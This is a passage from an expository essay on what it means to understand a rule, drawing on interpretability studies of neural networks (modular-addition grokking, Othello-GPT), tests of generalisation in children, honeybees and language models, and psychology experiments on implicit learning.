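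Perkins's objection that having a model is not enough also applies here. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who constantly misapplies it. A plausible model-based account therefore requires the model to guide behaviour, which makes performance a condition of understanding, though not the whole of it.

Researchers who find a piece of information in a network's activity therefore still need to test whether the network *uses* it. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a model had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are lost". When the experimenters erased the information about singular and plural from the model's internal activity, the model became worse at making the verb agree, which is good evidence that it had been relying on that information.

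A system can also perform well with a poor model of its subject. Chen and colleagues cite a program that was trained on taxi journeys and predicted routes well, although its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets.

### Requirements of history and experience

Chen and colleagues describe two further conditions that someone could add to either a model-based or an ability-based account.

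One argument concerns the system's history. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "class 949". Its internal structure shows which shapes and colours lead to this label, and its performance shows which pictures get it. To find out that the label means *strawberry*, one would look at its training photographs and at what the people who labelled them were referring to. Similarly, some philosophers argue that a language model can refer to Napoleon because people with a connection to Napoleon wrote the text it learnt from. Others reply that it would also need senses or an intention to communicate.

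History seems to matter more for understanding some things than others. Chen and colleagues imagine an artificial therapist that has learnt about a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different Alex would have left it in the same internal state, but arguably it understands only the Alex it has dealt with. Suppose, though, that a freak accident produced an exact copy of Tess. The copy could prove the digit test and adapt it to base eight, and it would be strange to deny that she understood divisibility just because she had never had a lesson. Chen and colleagues know of nobody who has developed the history requirement into a general account of understanding.

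The other condition is conscious experience. Chen and colleagues cite David Bourget and M. M. McSweeney among its defenders. To them, something like consciously imagining a thing seems essential to understanding it. You may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but you seem to understand this better after seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. In Stephen Turner's example, a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not yet experienced it, not that she misunderstands the word.

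Earlier philosophers of science, such as Carl Hempel, tended to dismiss the idea. A common objection is that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, as in Wittgenstein's example of the tune. This shows that the feeling is not sufficient for understanding, but not that someone could understand love or grief without any experience. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be the only way to *acquire* an adequate model of love, but that understanding consists in having the model.

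The experience requirement is much less plausible for arithmetic. Pictures of blocks may help Tess see why the digit test works, but her proof does not depend on them. But the requirement may explain some of the appeal of the Chinese Room. A Chinese speaker and the man with the rule book would have very different experiences while writing the same answer, and Chen and colleagues think this is partly why we are willing to say that only the speaker understands.

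### A network that adds modulo 113

Nobody can yet fully inspect how a person produces an answer, but researchers can come close with a very small neural network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how one such network does a kind of addition.

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. If the sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113. So 55 + 71, which is ordinarily 126, gives 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. It received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55.

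The network memorised the training pairs during about the first 1,400 passes through them. It did well on those pairs and badly on the rest, much as Maya does with her list. Its results on both sets then hardly changed until about pass 9,400, when its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly improved, reaching nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

The network had been changing internally during the long period when its results did not improve. The finished network adds using waves of five frequencies. The researchers removed these frequencies from the network's output at earlier stages of training. At first this made little difference to its answers on the training pairs. From about pass 1,400 it made them increasingly worse, so the network was coming to rely on the new method even for sums it had already memorised. The training included a penalty for large numerical values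 in the network, and the new method needed smaller values than memorising did. The jump in accuracy came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while the penalty was removing most of what remained of the memorised answers.

The new method treats numbers as turns of a circle. The number 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, and adding 71 means turning a further 71/113. This ends at the same position as 13/113 of a turn, because completing a full circle has the same effect as subtracting 113.

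The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. Let *w* be the angle for the number 1, which is 2πk/113 for a whole number *k* called the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers run round the circle once in order, and with *k* = 2 each step is twice as long. The network combines the two inputs *a* and *b* using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

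It then gives every possible answer *c*, from 0 to 112, the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 55 + 71, this happens only when *c* is 13.

One circle would not separate the right answer from the wrong ones very well. The 113 numbers are equally spaced round the circle, so 13 has a close neighbour on each side, and each neighbour scores 0.998. The neighbours are 12 and 14 when *k* = 1, and 63 and 76 when *k* = 52. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The number 63 scores 0.998 on the circle with *k* = 52 but nearly −1 on the circle with *k* = 35. If all five circles count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 14 gets about −2.

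Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Its errors increased considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, a standard measure of its error fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 artificial neurons in its main processing layer with formulas made from sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

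This is a real case close to what Searle and Block imagined. The network gave the same correct answers on its training pairs early and late in training, first from memory and later by calculation, so a teacher who saw only those answers would have noticed no difference. A defender of the ability view can reply that a test on unseen pairs reveals the difference. The network shows that a limited test can conceal a difference in how answers are produced, but the thought experiments require two systems that behave alike in every case, and its early and late versions do not.

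### Levels of understanding in language models

Researchers have since looked for comparable structures in larger networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use these findings to distinguish three levels of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected.

**Conceptual understanding** means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The evidence comes from *features*, patterns of internal activity that a network uses to tell inputs apart. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses are only to that bridge. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical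 form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote, although Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a dispute about how reliably the method used to find it identifies the features a model really uses.

**State-of-the-world understanding** means representing how things happen to be, and updating that representation when they change. The main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Othello is hard to follow from a list of moves, because a single move can change the colour of many discs. The researchers kept a quarter of the possible games out of the training, but the model still made legal moves in those games.

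The researchers tested whether Othello-GPT represented the board by training a second program to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, which it did with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then altered the activity that represented a disc, and the model's moves were then legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is stronger evidence than the accurate readings alone because it shows that the model's moves depend on its record of the board.

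**Principled understanding** means grasping a principle that unifies many separate facts. Beckmann and Queloz rely chiefly on the network that adds modulo 113, which replaced thousands of memorised sums with one compact procedure. They also cite research suggesting that large language models do ordinary addition using several frequencies at once. They think the small network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because its procedure depends on true facts of geometry, unifies all the sums and extends to new ones.

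By that standard, though, Amir would have principled understanding too. Adding digits is a compact procedure that relies on a true fact about powers of ten and works for numbers he has never seen. He doesn't know what the procedure is for or why it works, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network knows this either. It can't use its sums to count anything or say why turning a circle gives the right answer. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the circle is a better model than the digit test, because going round a circle has the same structure as addition modulo 113, whereas the instruction to add digits doesn't mention division. That is a real difference, but it gives the network a good model of only one operation, without the connections to sharing, factors and remainders that separate Tess from Amir.

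Beckmann and Queloz also warn that better mechanisms do not simply replace worse ones. The same language model may have memorised some answers, guess others from superficial clues and calculate the rest. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board. The researchers who noticed this suspected that simple shortcuts become less demanding for the model when few squares are left. So it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general understand, and Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking instead which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task.

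People also mix their methods. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 28. They usually know whether they are remembering or calculating, and can check a remembered answer by calculating it. If a model's mechanisms are not connected in this way, an examiner who finds a good one still does not know when the model will use it.

### Whether a mechanism answers Kripke's sceptic

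If researchers can look inside a network and see that it adds, they may seem to have found the kind of fact that Kripke's sceptic said did not exist. Kripke had argued that a finite machine fits infinitely many functions, and that only its designer's intentions determine which of its outputs are mistakes. Part of this argument does not apply to the network, because it can answer only 12,769 questions. The researchers can test it on all of them, which rules out any version of quus that differs from addition only on untested sums.

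The sceptic can still ask what the symbols mean. Suppose someone reads each symbol as standing for the next number up, so that the symbol the researchers call 55 means 56 (and the one they call 112 means 0). On this reading, the network takes 56 and 72 and gives 14. It calculates a + b − 1 modulo 113, although nothing inside it has changed. The two readings are similar because both describe combining turns of the same circle, and many rival rules do not fit that pattern. Looking inside the network therefore excludes most of the sceptic's alternatives, but excluding the rest requires referring to how the researchers use the symbols.

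The network's mistakes also counted as mistakes because the researchers had set it the task of addition. Early in training it gave wrong answers to most of the unseen pairs, but the same answers would be correct for some other mathematical function that agrees with addition on the training pairs. Beckmann and Queloz report a proposal that training gives a network's internal states a function, as natural selection gives one to the heart, so that they can fail to perform it. But training rewarded the network only for its answers to the 3,830 pairs in the training set, and other mathematical functions fit those equally well. The penalty for large values favoured simpler ones, which helps to explain why the network ended up adding. It doesn't explain why the network *ought* to have been adding before that.

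Knowledge of the rule also helps researchers to find the mechanism. Earlier studies of networks that *multiply* modulo a prime number found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a method that was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the confusion arose because the studies used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. A tool based on this fact reveals that a network trained on multiplication uses a few clear frequencies and multiplies by adding exponents.

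The pattern the researchers found was a fact about the network, not a result of their looking for multiplication. They chose the tool because they knew the task, but it could still have revealed another confusing mixture. Their interpretation depends more on the assumption that the network's symbols stand for numbers and that its task is to multiply them, which an examiner who is not a sceptic has no reason to give up.

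The view that production matters also faces a difficulty of its own, since its defenders have to say when two systems produce their answers in *the same way*. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks much like the one that Nanda and colleagues studied often add by a different method, which it calls the Pizza to distinguish it from the original Clock. Some of these networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues in response that, described more abstractly, both kinds of network carry out one algorithm, an approximate form of an old theorem for identifying a number from several of its remainders. Both descriptions could be accurate. Nobody would say that a pupil who adds the digits from right to left understands divisibility differently from Amir, who starts on the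 left, but a pupil who divides on paper clearly uses another method. For cases between these extremes, examining the systems' inner workings in more detail will not settle which differences in production are differences in understanding.

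## What correct performance on new cases shows

An examiner who cannot look inside a learner can still test the learner on new cases. Psychologists call this a transfer test when the new cases use different material from the training. Maya, who has memorised a list, fails such a test. A learner who passes must have something more general than a list, but it may still be a narrower rule than the one the examiner had in mind, as with Kripke's quus. Experiments with children, honeybees and language models have produced more realistic examples of these narrower rules.

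### Plurals of invented words

A child who says "witches" may have heard other people say it. Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), avoided this problem by inventing words. She showed nearly 90 children, aged between four and seven, a picture of a birdlike animal and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and left them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". 91% of the children said "wugs", a word they could not have memorised.

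English speakers pronounce the plural ending as an *s* sound in "hops", a *z* sound in "bids" and an extra syllable after a hissing or buzzing sound, as in "glasses". Nearly all the children could say "glasses", but when Berko showed them a "tass", which rhymes with "glass", only 36% said "tasses". Only 28% said "nizzes" for more than one "niz". Most of the others left the word unchanged, and said "one tass, two tass" with complete confidence.

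Most of these children therefore had a narrower rule than adults. They added *s* or *z* to a new word, but added nothing if it ended in a hiss or a buzz. That rule gives the same plurals as the adult rule for "wug" and most English nouns, so an experimenter who had tried only words like "wug" would have credited the children with the adult rule. The results also count against the idea that children form new plurals by copying the most similar word they know, because they would then have copied "glasses" and said "tasses".

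Berko saw that even "wugs" was weaker evidence than it looked. English does not allow an *s* sound right after a *g* at the end of a word, so a child who knows only that some hissing sound is needed will say *z* automatically. After *n*, *r* or a vowel, both sounds are possible, as in "hens" and "hence", and the child has to choose. Berko tested this with "lun", "tor" and "kra", and between 79% and 86% of the children chose correctly, so most had learnt which sound to add.

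The test is weaker evidence that children grasp the concept of *more than one*. A program that added an *s* to whatever noun followed the word "two" would also get "wugs" right. We assume the children know what the ending is for because of other things they do, such as noticing that a friend has two biscuits and they have only one.

### Honeybees that match colours and smells

In 2001 the biologist Martin Giurfa and his colleagues reported that honeybees could learn to choose whatever matched something they had just seen. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the experiment. Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. Inside, one arm displayed blue and the other yellow, and the bee found sugar solution only in the arm that matched the sample. The researchers changed the sample and moved the sugar between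 visits, so a bee that simply preferred one colour or one side would have done no better than chance.

A bee could still have learnt two separate habits, to choose blue after blue and yellow after yellow. After 60 training trials, the researchers therefore replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal stripes, which the bees had not seen in training. The bees chose the stripes that matched the sample. Other bees transferred the task from stripes to colours. *Small Brains, Smart Minds* (Srinivasan and Zhang, 2003) reports that bees trained to match odours went on to match colours. Bees also learnt to choose the stimulus that *differed* from the sample, and they transferred that as well.

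*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bees chose correctly about 75% of the time on both the old and the new material, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The bees got no sugar during the transfer tests, so they could not have learnt the new pairs as they went along.

Success in training doesn't guarantee success on new cases. In *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees*, ten bumblebees learnt to match objects to pictures, but only two of the eight tested with new objects chose correctly. Each of the eight made only one choice, so the test doesn't show much. The materials used can also affect the result. Chow et al. (2022), for example, found that bumblebees learnt a colour-matching task more slowly with some pairs of colours than with others.

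The honeybee experiment rules out the two separate habits, but Cope and colleagues show that a simple mechanism could produce the same results. Some cells in a honeybee's brain respond less strongly, by up to half, to something the bee has just met. They simulated a bee brain with this property and added a second group of cells that discourage the bee from approaching a stimulus. These cells fire only when overall activity is high, and therefore only for a stimulus that isn't a repeat. In the matching task, the discouragement grew stronger whenever a simulated bee approached the non-repeated stimulus and found no sugar. It grew weaker in the task that rewarded choosing the different stimulus. Because the second group responds to the amount of activity rather than to particular colours or patterns, the effects of training carry over to new stimuli. The simulated bees learnt at about the same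 rate as real ones and passed the transfer tests.

Real bees may therefore have learnt to avoid whatever they have not met in the last few moments. This rule leads to the same choice as "choose the same" on every trial of the experiment. The two rules would differ if a bee saw both colours just before choosing, or if it had to wait until the effect of the sample wore off. For this reason, Cope and colleagues accept that their network has only a limited form of the concept, and contrast it with capuchin monkeys, whose matching does not depend on the delay. Their explanation doesn't fit the bees perfectly, because the weakened response in the brain lasts for several minutes, while Giurfa reports that bees remember the sample for only about five seconds.

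Giurfa rejects several simpler explanations. One is that bees match because they tend to stay with the same kind of flower. He replies that bees stay with flowers that have fed them, whereas the sample at the entrance gave them no food, and that this habit could not explain how bees learn to choose the different stimulus. He also argues that ordinary learning by association would be tied to particular stimuli and so would not transfer to new ones. That argument does not work against the simulated network, which learns by association and does transfer.

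Matching by number is better evidence that bees do more than detect repeats. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees that had learnt to match groups of dots by number scored 79% on new arrangements of two dots and 70% on new arrangements of three. The sample and the correct answer looked different, so a weaker response to a repeated picture does not obviously explain the result. Giurfa adds that bees begin to fail at around four items. A bee that can match groups of two or three but not six has learnt a rule with a limited range, as most of Berko's children had.

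Someone who thinks of understanding as an ability will want to know how far the bees' matching extends, which further tests can show. If how the behaviour is produced matters too, we also need to know whether the bees compare two stimuli at all. Giurfa sees no conflict between the simulated network and his own view, and welcomes the network as a sign that a very small brain can support a concept.

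### Word problems and general formulas

Amir would pass any transfer test that only gave him longer numbers. Word problems are harder for him because he has to work out which procedure to use. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses word problems to test whether language models can form a general rule from one case and apply it to another.

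In one of their problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to replace the numbers with letters and write a formula for her daily income, (a − b − c)d. A paired problem has the same structure but describes a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The experimenters give the model its own formula and the new values, from which it should calculate an income of $3,485. They also ask the model to solve the second problem directly.

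Barman and colleagues tested ten models on 214 such pairs. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and SmolLM2 families and had between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. The researchers also switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering.

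Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were about equally accurate when they solved the problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When each model used its own formula, Qwen3-32B solved 86.9% and Qwen3-8B only 72.0%. With problems whose largest number had 13 digits, accuracy using the formulas fell to 43.5% for Qwen3-32B and 30.4% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the correct formula more than 85% of the time.

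The drop in accuracy with 13-digit numbers is probably mostly due to arithmetic errors. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B found the correct formula, it got 181 right with the original numbers and only 90 with the long ones. Given the long values without being asked to use a formula, it scored 45.3%, almost the same as when it used a formula. A person who wrote down (a − b − c)d and then got a 13-digit multiplication wrong would still have understood the problem about the eggs.

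Some other results in the same paper suggest that forming general expressions is not the hardest part of the task for these models. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a numbered list of operations, it wrote the correct general formula 99.8% of the time but calculated the correct number only 83.9% of the time. On simple addition and subtraction problems, both 8-billion-parameter models did worse with letters than with numbers, but some smaller models did better with letters when given five examples. The scoring for these simple problems counted a formula as wrong if it was equivalent to the expected one but written differently.

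The experimenters had told the models which quantities to replace with letters, so the models did not have to discover a rule from examples. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested that ability with a task psychologists had already given to people. The learner sees small sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out which of them are "wudsy". The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". After each set, the learner finds out which answers were right. The language models received the objects as written descriptions.

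Across four experiments, language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as the best earlier computer models of the task. Designers had built logical ideas such as *and*, *or* and *not* into the earlier models, but not into the language models. This is good evidence against the claim that neural networks need built-in logic to learn rules as people do. But Loo and colleagues measured how closely the models resembled people, including in their mistakes. Their task also had only 27 kinds of object, made from three sizes, three colours and three shapes, so it cannot show what happens to a rule when the cases keep getting larger, as they do in addition.

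### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues also trained six models to add, using 50,000 sums for each, and then tested them on longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got completely right after ordinary training.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
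| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

GPT-2 and OPT had hardly learnt to add, so their failure with longer numbers means little. The results for Llama and Lucie are more striking because both models were correct on nearly all new sums of the lengths they had practised. There are far too many 15-digit sums for a model to have memorised them, so an examiner who tested nothing longer would have had good reason to say that Llama could add.

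The researchers tried six remedies, three of them on addition. For the three smallest models, they entered each number digit by digit, lined up in columns, and added a separate component to write the answer. The models then got about 59% right on numbers one or two digits longer than in training, but only about 1.4% on numbers three or four digits longer. For the other three models, they left the text unchanged and added information about each number's size and digits. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 73% on the first group of longer numbers and 10% on the second, and it helped Llama and Lucie less. With the most successful remedy, which marked the column each digit belonged to, Qwen3-0.6B got 73% right on the first group and 34% on the second.

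They tried the other three on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B to start by assuming "yes", go through the list from left to right, and change to "no" at the first counterexample. This improved its answers for short and medium lists but not for long ones. They also trained small networks to write down the answer so far after each number, and tried changing how a network weighs the parts of its input. Writing down each step allowed the networks to handle longer lists, but they still failed abruptly beyond a certain length.

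### Telling slips from a missing rule

People make mistakes in long sums, and we do not usually conclude that they can't add. We distinguish between knowing the procedure and carrying it out without a slip. Barman and colleagues accept this distinction and propose a way to apply it. If a learner has the general rule, its accuracy should fall gradually as the task gets longer, because there are more chances to slip, whereas a sudden collapse in accuracy suggests that it never had the rule.

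If Llama-3.2-1B had made random slips at a steady rate per column, its score of 94% on numbers of up to 15 digits would have fallen to roughly 90% on numbers of 16 and 17 digits. It scored 0.1%, so random slips alone don't explain the drop.

A sudden collapse can still have more than one cause. An eight-digit calculator also fails suddenly, but only because its display is full. The column marks given to Qwen3-0.6B contained no information about carrying, yet they raised its score on the longest numbers from zero to 34%. Some of its trouble must therefore have been in lining up the digits rather than in adding them.

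Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether the model can represent the numerals and whether it can apply the procedure to them. They tried to separate these by training a simple program to read the last digit of the answer from Llama-3.2-1B's internal activity. The program's success rate rose from 12.7%, little better than guessing, when the model had ordinary training to 84.8% when it was trained with the added number information. The model still failed on longer sums, so having some useful information about the answer was not enough. The test doesn't show that the model could represent long numerals, since it used only numbers below 1,000.

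They got closer to separating the two by giving the models the whole procedure for column addition and asking them to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Random slips at a steady rate per digit would have lowered its score to about 48% on the longer sums, so from its answers alone it looks rather like a person who knows the method and sometimes slips.

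In its written working, it nearly always removed the right digits from the numbers it was adding, but it got the carry right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the answer and then gave the correct total of 96,460. Only 24 of its 90 correct answers to the five-digit sums came with correct working, so the procedure it wrote down did not produce the other 66.

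This is the clearest case in these experiments of a learner answering correctly without following the rule the examiner wanted it to follow. The errors in the record show that Qwen3-32B did not carry out the given procedure in writing, but they don't rule out that it had another way of adding. It may have followed a procedure that it did not write down, as a pupil might do a sum in his head and then invent the working.

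Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. As Loo and colleagues explain, people tend to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. Some researchers infer that everyday reasoning does not use logical rules. Others think that people have the rules but fail to apply them because their memory is limited or they misunderstand the question. Wrong answers alone do not settle whether a person or a model has the rules.

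We usually have much more evidence when we credit a person with addition. Her mistakes are of the kinds that Kripke's teacher would recognise, she can often find them when she checks, and she does better with a pencil than in her head. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, got 14% of the 35-digit sums right when Barman and colleagues asked it to plan and calculate step by step without giving it the procedure, compared with 26% when they asked only for the answer. That is a reason to judge this model differently from a person, at least when its longer reasoning is switched off.

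Barman and colleagues suggest that a speaker also differs from a model in that other people keep correcting the speaker, while a model in a test faces a fixed set of questions. This is true of most tests, but only because of how researchers run them. They could tell a model that it had forgotten to carry and see whether it did better on the next sum.

The difference in treatment is therefore justified by how each learner fails, not by one of them being human. If a class got 94% of its sums right with numbers of up to 15 digits but only 0.1% right with 17-digit numbers, their teacher would doubt that they had learnt to add in general. She would probably start by giving them squared paper to help them line up the digits.

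## People who can apply a rule but not state it, or state it but not apply it

As well as checking a learner's answers, an examiner can ask her to describe what she is doing. On Quine's strict standard, a rule guides only people who can state it, so a learner who couldn't state the rule would not be guided by it. Ryle held that people can act intelligently without first consulting a rule. Psychologists have since tried to measure how much people's ability to apply a rule differs from their ability to state it, and they have found cases of each ability without the other.

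### Letter strings from a hidden grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters such as MVT, MTTV and VXVRXR. They did not know that the strings came from an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit and writing down each letter produces a grammatical string. Reber then gave them 44 new strings and asked which fitted the rules. They classified 79% correctly, or about 35, while guessing would have got about 22 right. Yet they could not say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learnt the rules unconsciously, and called this implicit learning.

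The most thorough attack on the conclusion that people can learn something without being aware of it came from Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. They set two conditions that an experiment must meet to support it. Under the Information Criterion, the experimenter must ask about the knowledge that produces the performance. Under the Sensitivity Criterion, the questions must bring out everything relevant that the learner consciously knows.

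In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to produce more plurals but could not say what the murmur was for. Dulany found in 1961 that they thought the experimenter wanted them to keep naming the same kind of thing. Someone who got a murmur for "emeralds" went on to "rubies", which is also a plural. These people would fail a question about plurals, although they knew what they were trying to do.

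Reber's learners may have been in much the same position. Shanks and St. John argue that the learners mostly remembered fragments, such as which pairs of letters occur and which pairs can begin a string. In an experiment by Servan-Schreiber and Anderson, people wrongly accepted only 26% of the strings that contained an illegal fragment, but 50% of those that put legal fragments in an illegal order. They accepted just 70% of the grammatical strings they had already seen. Perruchet and Pacteau found that people could recognise the letter pairs from the training strings. Only 3 of the 25 seemed less familiar to them than any of the new pairs.

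The second condition matters too, because people leave a lot out when they answer an open question. Dienes and colleagues showed learners the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The learners revealed more knowledge this way than when they described the strings freely, and the test was slightly better at detecting what they knew than Reber's sorting task. Shanks and St. John conclude that the results can be explained without an extra store of unconscious knowledge. They admit that this assumes people choose the next letter consciously, when someone might choose a letter only because it feels right.

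Later work has not ended the dispute. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, quotes an experiment in which people classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. This is some evidence against Shanks and St. John's view, though it comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* reports credible experiments both for and against rule learning. It explains that grammars like Reber's cannot easily settle the question, because a list of the permitted fragments captures most of such a grammar. Some researchers have therefore moved to more complex grammars. Paul Reber (2013) argues that the controversy persists because implicit learning is defined by an absence of awareness, so its defenders have to prove a negative.

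An examiner who tests learners by asking them to describe the rule doesn't need to settle much of this. Picking the next letter is not the same as stating a rule, so the learners could do more than they could say, even if all their knowledge was conscious. In a 1978 experiment by Reber and Allen, people gave some justification for 821 of 2,000 judgements, most often by mentioning a pair of letters, and gave none for the rest.

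However, these learners are a poor example of people who grasp something they cannot express. Much of what they had learnt was a set of fragments, closer to Maya's list than to a rule. They probably knew a little more than that, because Altmann and colleagues found that people who had studied letter strings were about 5% better at classifying sequences of musical tones from the same grammar. But if a learner knows only part of a rule, her failure to state all of it accurately reflects what she knows.

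### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found doing without saying and saying without doing in the same kind of task. One of their tasks was a simulated sugar factory. The player chooses how many workers to employ, sees how much sugar the factory produces, and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. If *W* is the number of workers in hundreds and *P* is production in thousands of tons, the factory follows the equation

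new *P* = 2 × *W* − old *P*.

Both quantities run from 1 to 12, and any result outside that range becomes 1 or 12. On about two thirds of turns the computer also moves production up or down by 1,000 tons at random.

The equation is short, but the factory behaves oddly. Suppose production is at 6,000 tons and the player sets the workforce at 900. Without the random changes, production jumps to 12,000 tons. If the player sensibly leaves the workforce at 900, production falls back to 6,000 tons and keeps alternating between the two levels.

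Practice made Berry and Broadbent's players better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Spoken or written instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk aloud as they worked. Talking aloud without instruction affected neither their control nor their answers.

Berry and Broadbent also found that better players tended to give worse answers on the questionnaire. Some psychologists took this to mean that people have two ways of learning that interfere with each other. *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a simpler explanation. The questionnaire included questions such as "production is 6,000 tons and you now hire 900 workers, what happens next?" Players who keep missing the target see many more such situations than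 players who soon reach it and stay near it, so they have more experience to draw on when answering.

Buchner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 38 students in Bonn, who each played two blocks of 30 turns. A turn counted as successful if production was between 8,000 and 10,000 tons. The students averaged 7.6 successful turns in the first block and 9.1 in the second, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Afterwards they answered about 5 of 12 questions correctly, when guessing would have got them about 3. As the researchers had predicted, the better players had met fewer different situations, and the students who had met more of them answered more questions correctly. The researchers expected this pattern only in the middle stages of learning, because a complete beginner would do badly at both tasks and someone who had worked out the equation would do well at both.

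The players' failure to describe the equation is also less surprising given how they play. *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model* reports that a few simple habits can account for up to 86% of players' first ten choices: starting with 700 to 900 workers, changing the number by up to 200 if production misses the target, and changing it by no more than 100 if production hits. A player could describe these habits accurately and still fail a questionnaire about how the factory works. Such a questionnaire does not meet Shanks and St. John's Information Criterion, because it doesn't test what the player learnt, which is how to respond to the factory.

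It doesn't explain why instruction failed to help. Someone who knows the equation and the current production can work out how many workers to hire by rearranging the equation. If production is 5,000 tons and the target is 9,000, the sum is (9 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7, which means 700 workers. Players who could answer questions about the equation apparently did not do this while they played.

### A shortcut that children use before they report it

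A child can work out 18 + 24 − 24 by adding 24 and then subtracting it, or notice that the two 24s cancel and say 18 at once. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave children in their second year of school sums of this kind over eight sessions, to find out when each child discovered the shortcut and whether she knew that she had.

They timed the child on every sum and recorded how she said she had solved it. Adding and subtracting 24 takes much longer than ignoring both 24s. If a child answered too quickly to have done the arithmetic but did not mention the shortcut, they concluded that she had used it without being able to report it.

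Almost 90% of the children went through a stage like this, usually a short one. Among children who received such sums on every trial, 80% reported the shortcut within five trials of when their speed first showed they were using it.

This experiment meets Shanks and St. John's criteria better than the grammar experiments do. The researchers asked the children about the shortcut they were using, straight after each sum, before they had time to forget. Most of the children could describe the shortcut a few sums later, so they did not lack the words for it. A sceptic could still suggest that some children knew what they were doing and kept quiet, perhaps because skipping the arithmetic felt like cheating.

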